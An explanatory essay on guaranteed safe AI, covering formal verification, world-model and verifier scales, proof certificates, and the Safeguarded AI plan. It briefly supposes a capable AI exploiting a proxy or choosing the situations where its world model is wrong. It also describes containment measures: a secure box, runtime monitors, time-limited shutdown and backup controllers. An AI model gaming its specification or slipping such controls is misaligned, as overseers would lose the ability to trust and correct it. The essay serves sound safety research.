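# How strong must the guarantee be? Disagreements among proponents of guaranteed safe AI

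## What does it mean to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is a mathematical argument, which outsiders can check, that the system stays within stated limits or leaves them only with a stated probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and describes three parts that together produce the guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects or behaviours are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

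AI developers mostly test a model before release, ask people to attack it, and fix the faults they find. The proponents of GS AI agree that this is too weak for the most capable systems. They disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be, and about whether it should apply to an AI's actions, the chips it runs on, or software it wrote. The terms they use come from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving things about programs, and a very small program is enough to introduce them.

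### A program that caps a dose

Suppose a function inside a medicine pump takes two whole numbers, the dose in milligrams that a nurse requests and the patient's weight in kilograms, and returns the smaller of the requested dose and twice the weight. The limit of 2 mg per kilogram is invented, but *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* reports that programmable pumps in clinics routinely have software limits on dose and rate.

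Suppose a tester runs the function on a thousand pairs of numbers, drawn at random from the mix that nurses enter, and every answer stays within the limit. The tester can then conclude with 95% confidence that the function fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs. That is already a quantitative claim, but it holds only while the mix stays the same, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation.

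Testing can show that a program has no bugs if its possible inputs are finite and every one is tried, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra therefore slightly overstated the limits of testing when he remarked that it can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. But trying every input can take too long. Two 32-bit numbers form about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

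A proof is faster than checking each pair separately. It starts from a specification, here the statement that for every request r and every weight w, the result lies between 0 and 2w. If r is greater than 2w, the function returns 2w. Otherwise it returns r, which is at most 2w. The result therefore never exceeds the upper limit for any pair.

The proof fails at the lower bound because nothing in the code excludes a request of −5, which the function would pass to the pump. A thousand tests with sensible doses would never have found this. The programmer can now repair the code or add an assumption that r and w are never negative (a "precondition"), which whatever part of the pump calls the function must then satisfy. Because the proof must cover all inputs, even unrealistic ones, the precondition also needs an upper limit on w, since with signed 32-bit numbers 2w overflows for patients heavier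 than about a billion kilograms.

Whoever finds a proof writes it out step by step in a formal language. A small, trusted program called a proof checker can then check this record, called a proof certificate, mechanically, so nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. Finding a proof may take years of skilled work, but checking one is routine, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code suffice for it. Much of the hope for GS AI rests on this asymmetry, because an untrusted AI can still search for proofs if the checker rejects faulty ones.

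The checker and the processor it runs on must also be correct. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. One well-documented example is the trusted base of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) whose developers proved that its code behaves as its specification requires. Klein (2009) listed what the original proof assumed to be correct, which was the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware, and added, "we prove everything else". The list is now shorter because, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output on supported processors. The proof still does not cover about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code, and it still assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

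The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, while small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but outside testers had a similar experience with CompCert, a compiler that also comes with a correctness proof. After about six CPU-years of trying, they could not get the version then under development to produce wrong code, though they succeeded with every other compiler they tested.

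Even a flawless proof with a tiny trusted base can prove the wrong thing. A function that returns 0 for every request satisfies the dose specification but gives the patient no medicine. The specification could also require the function to return any request within the limit unchanged, but 2 mg per kilogram may still be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. The difference between what a specification requires and what people meant by it is called the specification gap. The seL4 developers still test code they have already verified, partly to check whether the kernel does what they intended and not just what they specified.

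For an AI system with broad tasks, the gap is much harder to narrow. Nobody has a settled formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Anyone using this definition must still choose the default and assign a value to every outcome. A measurable proxy for harm may track actual harm well enough in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

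### From the program to the patient

The claims so far have been about the numbers that go into a function and come out of it, but patients care about what happens to them. *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a list from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, includes a pump that reads one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 mL an hour becomes 100. It also includes a screen that leaves the unit unclear, so that a user enters a weight in pounds where the pump needs kilograms. A 70 kg patient weighs about 154 pounds. If the user entered 154, the dose function would allow 308 mg instead of 140, and the theorem about the function would still be true.

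Other failures do not involve the software. In 2019 Medtronic began recalling insulin pumps in which a broken or missing retainer ring could leave the reservoir loose. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall MiniMed 670G System with SmartGuard* (2020) lists over-delivery and under-delivery of insulin as possible results.

Proving anything about the patient therefore requires a mathematical description of the keypad, the motor, the tubing and the body. Parts of such a description exist for insulin pumps. Researchers model how glucose and insulin interact in the body, and *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes how they use these models to generate cohorts of virtual patients on which to evaluate automated pumps. With such a model, one can try to prove that the patient's blood sugar never falls below a given level. Dalrymple and colleagues express the difference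 in terms of input-output relations, which can be specified without a world model, and input-outcome relations, which require one.

How much of the world the world model must cover depends on the claim being guaranteed. When an AI translates a program from one programming language to another, the world model in their example contains only constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the model must cover whatever determines whether advice turns out badly.

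A body never behaves exactly like the equations that model it. The difference between the world model and the world is called the model gap, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for its effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system has been proved to meet its specification in the model for n steps, then one should believe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n that it meets the specification in reality. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound is about 75% after one day and practically zero after a year. The pump may still work well, since a wrong model need not lead to harm, but the proof no longer supports the claim that it meets its specification. To keep the bound at 99% for a year, ε must be no more than about one in ten million.

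The proof also does not supply ε. Someone has to estimate it from data, which may not resemble the future. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research on learning world models with measurable error. This would help, but it remains a programme for future agents.

Engineers can also deal with the model gap by making the model deliberately too permissive. If a real patient's sensitivity to insulin lies somewhere between two values, the model can let it take any value in a wider range and change at any moment. A controller that keeps the modeled patient safe in every such case will keep the real one safe too. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A proof of safety in the model therefore carries over to the real system.

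Some good controllers will fail verification. A verifier is sound if every controller it certifies meets the specification, and complete if it certifies every controller that does. A verifier that rejects every controller is sound but useless. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for programs in general. Safety engineers therefore keep soundness and give up some completeness. An over-cautious model reduces completeness further, because the verifier then rejects controllers over dangers that exist only in the model.

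A guarantee also depends on what kind of uncertainty the model contains. Suppose a patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar on a given day is 1 in 10,000 with regular meals and 1 in 100 if the patient skips one. A Bayesian assigns a probability to skipping, perhaps 5%, and averages, which gives a risk of about 6 in 10,000. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, one assigns no single probability and instead considers the whole set of possibilities. A guarantee has to hold for each of them, so the figure here is 1 in 100. This figure holds even if the 5% estimate is badly wrong, though the Bayesian figure is more useful if the estimate is right.

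Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that can handle both. For human behaviour, they suggest specifying a set of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to check every one, because a model of people that is accurate and understandable may not be possible to build.

### Definition 3.1

With these terms in place the joint paper's central definition is fairly easy to read. Under Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. Each of the world model and the specification may be a single one, a set, or a probability distribution over several. There are three conditions:

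1. The specification, which is probabilistic, encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, and these should ideally come from collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

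An appendix to the paper puts this into symbols. A policy π maps an AI's past observations and actions to a probability distribution over its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with one member represents ordinary probabilistic uncertainty, while a set with several represents Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the patient's blood sugar stays above the limit. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in "some permissible set".

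The definition specifies the form of a guarantee but not its strength. Whoever chooses the permissible set decides how strong the guarantee must be, and could require 0.999999 or accept 0.9.

The definition also allows the verifier to provide several kinds of assurance. A proof certificate can establish that the pump never breaks the specification in the model, whatever the inputs. A probabilistic bound establishes that the chance of a violation in the model is at most, say, one in a million. An asymptotic guarantee is weaker, because the verifier gives an estimate that would converge on a correct bound with unlimited computation but may be wrong at any given moment. Dalrymple and colleagues include it especially for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour in question. The definition also allows any "other comparable assurance", but does not specify what would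 be comparable. The paper ranks verifiers, world models and specifications on numbered scales, but the definition lists all these forms of assurance without ranking them.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats formal verification as a special case of quantitative assurance, one that gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that, with the methods of mid-2025, neither formal verification nor the wider field could give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

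### Who signed, and what they had proposed before

The joint paper has 17 authors. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then at the British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. The other six core authors are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the Mila institute, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research, and Christian Szegedy of x.AI. The contributing authors are Alessandro Abate, Joseph Halpern, Clark Barrett, Ding Zhao, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Jeannette Wing, Joshua Tenenbaum, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber. Ammann and Goldhaber also coordinated the project.

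Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple say the paper began at the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023, where they found that their separate research plans were similar. They therefore do not claim to have invented the three-part design, which they trace back as far as a problem-solving program from 1961. The paper's stated purpose is to identify the convergence among these plans.

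Its central examples are seven earlier agendas: Szegedy's 2020 proposal to have machines translate informal mathematics into formal proofs, Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2021), *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* by Seshia and two co-authors (2022), Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Dalrymple's plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme (2024), and Bengio's essay on a "cautious scientist" AI (2024).

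Four programmes with different aims have grown out of this material. The world-model programme, which is mainly Dalrymple's, would verify an AI's policy against a formal model of the AI's environment. His 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI is one statement of the programme.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use hardware to enforce proof-carrying code, which is code that comes with a proof that it obeys a stated policy. The hardware would be "provably compliant", their term for devices with a proof that they meet their specification, including how they respond to tampering.

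Bengio is the main proponent of the Bayesian programme, which would block any action if its probability of harm, estimated over many possible theories of the world, is too high.

The component programme aims to verify bounded pieces of software or hardware now and gradually widen the range. It has no single founder, but two of the core authors do work closely related to it, Seshia on proving a system safe part by part and Szegedy on automating proofs.

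Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose modest near-term devices, which count as component work. One example is a computer with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials. Bengio has his own programme, but the joint paper includes his way of learning theories from data as one method of building a world model, so Dalrymple's programme could use it too.

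## How do the proponents themselves rank the strength of guarantees?

Nora Ammann said in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the joint paper, that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now state that a particular bridge, if nobody overloads it, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in the next ten years. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber wants similar statements about AI, for example that a system that draws up plans for power infrastructure has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the specified tolerances.

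How much assurance such a figure gives depends on the world model, specification and verifier behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from W0 to W5, specifications from S0 to S7 and verifiers from V0 to V10. A higher level means a method would give more assurance if it succeeded. The scales don't measure how likely it is to succeed, so something nobody knows how to build can still rank high.

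### From learned simulators to the laws of physics

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| W0 | Nothing explicit. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
| W1 | A simulator learned from data, whose inner workings people cannot interpret. |
| W2 | A learned model that generates many causal theories. People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to known scientific models. |
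| W3 | One or more causal models that human experts have audited in full. |
| W4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
| W5 | No model. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

For an insulin pump, a W1 model could be a neural network that predicts a patient's next glucose reading from earlier ones, without anyone knowing how it does so. At W2, a network would generate theories of how food, insulin and exercise affect blood sugar. There may be far too many for physiologists to read, but they can check whether the network gives enough weight to the published theories. At W3, physiologists have reviewed every equation the verifier uses.

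Auditing the W3 model gives a reason to trust it that depends less on future patients resembling past ones, but it does not make the model more accurate. Experts can approve equations that omit a drug interaction nobody has thought of, and an opaque simulator trained on many patients may predict better.

W4 is far more ambitious. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked for proof that harm is "impossible according to the laws of physics". He argued that merely trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, which might, for example, design a pandemic. For the pump, W4 would require a proof that the model includes everything physics allows the pump and the patient's body to do. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender of the approach acknowledged that no detailed computational model of the human body exists yet, but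 thought AI tools might help to build one before very long. Even a W4 proof would need facts that physical laws do not supply, such as what is in the pump's reservoir when it starts.

The W scale also does not measure how much of the world a model covers. The same defender pointed out that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the Earth's climate. Audited models of a single bridge and of a national economy would both be at W3, although the economy would be much harder to model correctly.

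### Guarantees without a world model

W0 and W5 are at opposite ends of the scale, but neither has an explicit world model. At W0, the system depends on unwritten assumptions about the world. At W5, the specification must hold whatever the world is like. In the notation of the paper's appendix, the value ψ(π, m) that a specification assigns to a policy π must be acceptable for every possible world model m.

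The theorem about the dose function is of this kind, because it concerns only the function's numerical inputs and outputs. Another example, from the online discussion, is a proof that a program finishes within a fixed amount of time and memory. A third is a proof that nobody can break a cryptographic protocol, given certain assumptions, which typically include the difficulty of some mathematical problem. Such a proof doesn't need a predictive model of the people who use the protocol.

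"Every possible world" is a slight exaggeration, since the processor could overheat and flip a bit. W5 removes the model gap, but the guarantee still assumes that the hardware works correctly unless somebody verifies it separately.

Other properties that sound like facts about software need at least a simple world model. Three examples from the discussion are that an AI never copies itself to an external computer, never communicates outside a trusted channel, and never tampers with a particular sensor. Proving the first requires specifying what counts as an external computer and how data could reach it. If a technician can carry a disk out of the building, a proof about network traffic is insufficient. The defender claimed that such a model "might not need to be all that detailed", which is plausible if engineers can physically close off most of the routes.

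W5 also severely limits what one can guarantee. If a user enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the theorem about the dose function does not protect the patient. W5 is clearly better than W3 for answering questions about the program, but a W5 proof cannot answer questions about the patient. An audited model of the body at least provides an answer that people can criticise.

### What the best specification would require

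The scale for specifications runs from S0, no specification, to S7, a specification that captures everything people might want in every context. An S7 specification would cover how the pump should treat a patient with failing kidneys and when a general-purpose assistant should keep a secret. No one has anything close to it. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, thought it was fairly clear how to apply the framework to self-driving cars, but he considered general-purpose specification and general-purpose world modelling large open research problems.

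No system can be at the top of both scales, because S7 is incompatible with W5. Most of what people want concerns outcomes, such as staying healthy or keeping their savings, and whether an AI's output leads to those outcomes depends on the world. A specification that covers everything people want therefore requires an extensive world model. A proponent has to choose between a broad claim about the world and a narrower but more certain claim about a program.

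A lower level can also be the better choice in practice. Hospital staff can read and dispute a rule that blood sugar must stay above a given value. They could hardly do that with a formula meant to contain all human wishes, and an error in the formula might go unnoticed for years. S7 ranks highest on the S scale on the condition that the formula is correct.

### The V8 threshold

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from V0, which gives no guarantee, through several kinds of testing to formal proof near the top. Asymptotic guarantees, which they accept in Definition 3.1, are at V6 and V7. But in section 3.4 they write that strong guarantees need V8, V9 or V10.

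Suppose a verifier estimates a pump's risk by averaging over many possible explanations of a patient's records. Its sampling algorithm starts with one explanation and repeatedly moves to a similar one. Most explanations involve ordinary differences in insulin sensitivity, but a few involve a rare hormone deficiency that makes low blood sugar much more likely. With unlimited time, the algorithm would visit every explanation in the right proportion. After only an hour, it may not have reached the rare deficiency. Its risk estimate would then be too low, and its output may look exactly like a successful run's.

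A bound that holds after a finite amount of work, by contrast, has a known allowance for error when the computation stops. If every simulated run is an independent draw from the world model, about three million runs without a failure establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the model is below one in a million. The remaining 5% allows for bad luck in the sampling, and the bound still applies only to the model.

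The two passages are consistent if Definition 3.1 determines which systems belong to the family and section 3.4 describes what its members should aim for. A system could then be "guaranteed safe" without having a strong guarantee. That would be an awkward use of the word, and it would fit badly with the paper's abstract, which describes "high-assurance" guarantees and a verifier that supplies "an auditable proof certificate". For a V6 estimate, an auditor could check that the algorithm ran correctly, and even check a proof that it eventually converges, but could not check that it had converged by the time it stopped.

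The paper's purpose probably explains the looser definition. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the paper is a position paper about a family of approaches whose proponents differ on how to implement the shared design. A definition that required at least V8 would have been hard to reconcile with Bengio's plan, which relies on learned approximations that become exact only in the limit.

The notation in Appendix B leaves the matter open, because it allows the verifier to estimate ψ(π, m) instead of computing it. Suppose the permissible set contains every value from 0.999 upwards, the true value is 0.99 and the verifier's estimate is 0.9995. The system passes, although its chance of a violation in the model is ten times the permitted maximum. A stricter definition would subtract the largest possible error from the estimate before comparing the result with the threshold. An asymptotic verifier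 could not meet this requirement, because there is no known limit on its error when it stops.

The appendix makes explicit that ψ takes both a policy and a world model, so a value of 0.999 is meaningless without knowing which world model was used to compute it. The same policy may get 0.999 in a learned simulator and 0.95 in an audited model.

### Where the agendas fit

The seven earlier agendas require different things of a world model and a verifier, and these requirements roughly indicate where each agenda fits on the scales. Tegmark and Omohundro's is near the top of both. They want machine-checked proofs, and they want proofs about physical devices to rest on physics, as at W4. Their proofs about software alone would be W5.

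Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI fits W3, since human experts and AI systems would together write mathematical models that people can inspect. His verifier would produce certificates, including for bounds on probability, so he too aims above the V8 threshold. Bengio's "cautious scientist" would learn a distribution of causal theories from data, which corresponds to W2, and would estimate the probability of harm with methods at V6 or V7. Dalrymple and Bengio therefore disagree partly about who has to understand the world model and partly about what a verifier may leave unproved.

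Szegedy's proposal for automating formal proofs naturally belongs high on the V scale, with W5 for any program whose specification does not mention the world. Seshia and his co-authors treat modelling an uncertain environment as a central difficulty of verifying AI. They want explicit models whose assumptions engineers can examine, which is closest to W3. A verification claim usually says that a program satisfies a property, and Wing adds the distribution of data on which it should do so. Her world model can therefore be as small as a description of the inputs a classifier will receive.

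Russell is harder to place because he focuses mainly on the specification. He proposes a machine that pursues what people prefer, is uncertain what that is, and learns about it from their behaviour. This comes closest to S7 in ambition, although the machine never has a finished formula for human preferences. He hopes to prove that such a machine benefits people, given certain assumptions about them, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would rather prove something much narrower with almost no assumptions about people.

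### Why the scales give no single ranking

The three scales allow 6 × 8 × 11 = 528 combinations. For the same question, one combination is clearly stronger than another if it is higher on at least one scale and lower on none. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way, and adding up the levels would not help, because the levels are only ordered. The paper does not imply that neighbouring levels are equally far apart, or that moving from V6 to V9 is worth as much as moving from W1 to W4.

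A V9 proof that a pump is safe in a learned simulator (W1) has a better verifier but a worse world model than a V6 estimate that the pump meets the same specification in audited causal models (W3). Either could give the stronger guarantee, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the simulator is wrong with probability at most one in 10,000 at each step, the V9 proof supports a confidence of about 90% that the real pump meets its specification over 1,000 steps. Suppose the audited models are wrong with probability at most one in ten million at each step, and the V6 verifier estimates a 99.9% chance that the pump meets the specification in them. If that estimate is at most one percentage point too high, the guaranteed chance for the real pump over the same 1,000 steps is nearly 99%. If the sampling algorithm missed something important and the estimate is 20 points too high, the guaranteed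 chance falls to about 80%.

Someone choosing between the pumps would need to know how far off the estimate is and how often the simulator is wrong, but the level numbers don't include either figure. The audited models' lower error rate is also an assumption of the example and doesn't follow from the level numbers.

### How model error swamps a proof

The 90% comes from the bound (1 − ε)^n, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.90 at 1,000 steps and 0.37 at 10,000. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes reaches 1,000 steps in about three and a half days and 10,000 in about five weeks.

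The footnote's policy is certain to be safe in the model. Suppose instead that the verifier has proved only that the chance of a violation in the model during the whole period is at most one in a million, the figure that Goldhaber and Ammann use. Subtracting this figure from (1 − ε)^n gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy is safe in reality. At 1,000 steps, the bound drops from 0.904833 to 0.904832. The allowance for model error, about 9.5%, is roughly 95,000 times as large as the allowance for failures within the model.

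Replacing the probabilistic bound with a perfect proof would therefore improve the overall guarantee by one part in a million, whereas reducing ε from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would raise it from about 90% to 99%. The two allowances would be equal over 1,000 steps if ε were about one in a billion. Nobody could establish such a rate just by watching one pump, since even a billion five-minute steps would take about 9,500 years, though observations from many pumps could be combined.

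The formula also requires ε to be a limit on the chance of error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the share of runs in which the model is wrong at a given step, errors at different steps may occur in different runs, and the bound becomes 1 − nε. This is still 0.90 at 1,000 steps but zero at 10,000. Past data could also give a misleading ε for a capable AI, because an AI that searches for plans that score well in the model may choose the situations where the model is wrong.

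By these calculations, effort is better spent on world models than on stronger verifiers wherever the claim concerns the outside world. The calculations do not apply to W5 proofs, which have no ε, and they matter less for a deliberately permissive model that does in fact include everything the system can do. Tegmark and Omohundro can therefore accept them as an argument for W4 or W5. Bengio can accept them as an argument for considering many theories, since a perfect proof adds little if the verifier relies on one wrong theory.

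### A portfolio of approaches

Dalrymple and colleagues claim that the approaches form a complementary portfolio, which could mean that some will succeed if others fail. The scales partly support this reading, because a proof about a program does not need the model of the human body that a proof about a patient does. But the approaches also share risks. If nobody can learn or write down a good enough model of the world, neither Dalrymple's plan nor Bengio's can support broad claims about outcomes, and a proof about a chip or a program cannot substitute for either plan.

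Work on one approach might also help with complementary ones. Experts at W3 could audit theories that an AI has learned at W2, and better automatic theorem proving would help anyone who needs a certificate. But whoever defines the permissible set for a powerful system still has to decide whether an asymptotic estimate is enough to let it act, which means choosing between Bengio's answer and the V8 threshold.

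Labenz reports on The Cognitive Revolution that Ammann and Goldhaber also see all of GS AI as one part of a broader set of measures for managing AI risk. One can accept this and still doubt that GS AI's branches fit together, since a set of safety measures may well include two that rest on incompatible views of what a guarantee is.

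## Can an AI's actions be proved safe against a model of the physical world?

Dalrymple's world-model programme aims to prove claims about physical things, such as blood sugar and power lines, as well as the software that controls them. He first described it in December 2022, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that could help humanity through the years when AI may threaten human survival, without anyone having to trust the system. The architecture therefore separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, making plans, and acting in real time. MuZero, a program that plays Go and other games, already has such a separation, because it plans using a learned model of the game.

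The plan relies on four hypotheses. The first is that people and AI systems can write a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose and that some group of people fully understands. The second is that there is a set of warning signs, also understandable to people, and that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero. The third is that researchers can train an AI so that an algorithm can prove limits on its behaviour in the model. The fourth is that a time limit on the AI's task can stop it from making irreversible changes.

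Dalrymple expected that if one of these hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible for the third hypothesis, since a missing proof is hard to overlook. It is less convincing for the first, because a controller can pass every check within a model that omits something important, and people may discover the omission only once the controller is running.

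Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a more modest plan for the British research programme. The programme would demonstrate, in at least one narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid, a verified AI that outperformed existing operations and coped better with disruptions. ARIA has since changed the programme's aim to having fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts, but the 2024 design is still a detailed proposal for proving things about the physical world.

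### The workflow as first designed

Human experts first write the world model with AI assistants of roughly human-level ability, which could extract equations from scientific papers, clean up measurements and suggest changes. The experts review each change. For an electricity grid, the model would describe the lines, the generators and how demand varies. Dalrymple also wants models from different fields to fit together because, for example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes when people use electricity. The model can use a single probability where there is good evidence for one, and Knightian uncertainty elsewhere.

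Next, the people affected agree on what the system must not do and how much risk they will accept. Dalrymple's example of such a specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that somebody comes to harm under the AI's control who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

A specification that compares the AI's actions with doing nothing can allow serious harm. A patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin comes to serious harm. If the specification counts any serious injury as harm, a pump that gives this patient a dangerous overdose doesn't violate it, because the patient would have come to harm anyway. Comparing the AI with the pump's existing software would avoid this, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The architecture in Dalrymple's 2022 post includes AI services that look for plans like this, which satisfy the specification but have results people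 would strongly disapprove of.

An AI then trains a controller for the task and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. If the proof fails, the verifier can return a counterexample, such as a heatwave in which the controller overloads a line, and the AI trains the controller further on that case. In ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), the AI that does this work may be too dangerous to deploy, so it would work inside a secure box and have to deliver a controller with a certificate that the solution is correct and that no other solution exists.

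A formally verified proof checker rejects the controller unless the certificate proves that the risk is below the agreed limit. If it passes, people decide whether to deploy it. The 2024 thesis asked for certificates, but the call for proposals also allowed asymptotic guarantees, which fall below the V8 threshold.

After deployment, a runtime monitor compares sensor data with the world model, especially the assumptions the proof uses. If the data don't match the model, the system can switch to a backup controller that performs the task less well but meets the safety specification in a wider range of situations.

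### A certificate worked through

The certificate is probably the hardest part of this workflow to picture, because a short piece of mathematics has to limit what happens over an unlimited time in an uncertain world. A supermartingale, one kind of certificate on Dalrymple's list, can do this, and a small example is easy to check by hand.

Suppose the water in a tank starts at its normal level, which we call 0 cm. Every minute it rises by 1 cm with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls by 1 cm. The tank overflows at 10 cm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the level in this model can fall without limit. How likely is the tank ever to overflow? Simulating a million minutes would not settle this, because the tank could overflow in the next minute.

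The certificate is the function B(x) = 2^(x−10), where x is the level. It equals 1 at the overflow level, 1/2 one centimetre below it, and 1/1024 at the starting level. The checker has to confirm that B is never negative, that it is at least 1 at level 10, and that it doesn't grow on average from one minute to the next. The first two are obvious. For the third, the level becomes x + 1 with probability 1/3 and x − 1 with probability 2/3, so the average value of B after one minute is

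1/3 × 2^(x−9) + 2/3 × 2^(x−11) = (2/3 + 1/3) × 2^(x−10) = B(x).

Imagine a very large number of such tanks, each of which stops changing once it overflows. The average of B starts at 1/1024 and stays there, however many minutes pass. B is 1 for every tank that has overflowed and at least 0 for the rest, so if more than one tank in 1,024 had overflowed, the average would be above 1/1024. The chance that a tank ever reaches 10 is therefore at most 2^−10, or about 0.001.

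The bound is also exact in this case. In tanks that never overflow, the level drifts down and B approaches zero, so in the long run the average of B comes entirely from tanks that have overflowed. Finding a suitable B can be difficult, but checking it takes only the few lines above.

The chance of an overflow is still at most about 0.001 under Knightian uncertainty. Suppose we know only that the probability p that the level rises is never above 1/3. The value of p may change every minute and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The average of B after one minute is then B(x) × (1/2 + 3p/2), which is no larger than B(x). The factor increases with p, so the checker needs to test only the worst case, p = 1/3, to cover every allowed value.

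If p is really 0.4, the model is wrong, even though the proof contains no error. The factor is then 1.1, so B grows by 10% a minute on average and the argument no longer applies. The true chance of an overflow is (0.4/0.6)^10, or about 0.017, which is nearly 18 times the certified limit.

### How large a system can a certificate cover?

A real controller has many variables, and often neither it nor the certificate is a simple formula. Researchers can train one neural network to control the system and another to serve as B, which is called a neural certificate. The verifier must still show that B doesn't grow on average for every state, not just for those seen in training.

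One way to prove an action safe is to divide the model's possible states into small boxes and prove a bound for each box. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 boxes, six give a trillion, and ten give 10^20. Checking the boxes for ten variables would take more than 3,000 years at a billion boxes a second. A verifier can save much work by using larger boxes where the danger is remote, but a national power grid has thousands of variables, and no choice of box size makes it practical to treat them all together.

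Dalrymple's thesis proposes using logical arguments to split the large or unbounded range of states in such problems into finitely many cases, each of which a simpler certificate would cover. For a grid, this might mean proving that each region stays within its limits as long as its neighbours do. The connections between regions then become the difficult part, because a failure in one region can violate the assumption behind the next region's proof.

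According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA has funded theoretical work on these questions. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads a project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events. For example, a requirement might be that whenever the tank's level rises above 7, it later returns below 3. The function B above cannot establish this. Alessandro Abate, who contributed to the joint paper, leads an Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents in the world.

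### Short horizons and a controller to fall back on

A guarantee for all time is often unnecessary, and a guarantee for a short period can hold even if the model is much less accurate. The tank can overflow within the first ten minutes only if it rises ten times in a row. The chance of this is about 0.00002 with p = 1/3, 0.0001 with p = 0.4, and 0.001 with p = 0.5, although a tank with p = 0.5 is certain to overflow eventually.

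In her response to critics of GS AI, Ammann points to an option in the joint paper that takes advantage of this. Operators would deploy an AI for a limited time, and the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again.

But during its ten safe minutes, a controller could bring the system to a state where it can no longer prevent a violation. If the level reaches 9 in the ninth minute, no violation has occurred yet, but the tank overflows a minute later with probability 1/3. The proof therefore has to cover both the ten minutes and the state of the system when they end.

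Dalrymple's thesis describes a design for this called the black-box simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, and a simple backup controller. Before the advanced controller takes each action, the verifier must certify that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterward. If the verifier can't certify this in time, the backup takes over immediately.

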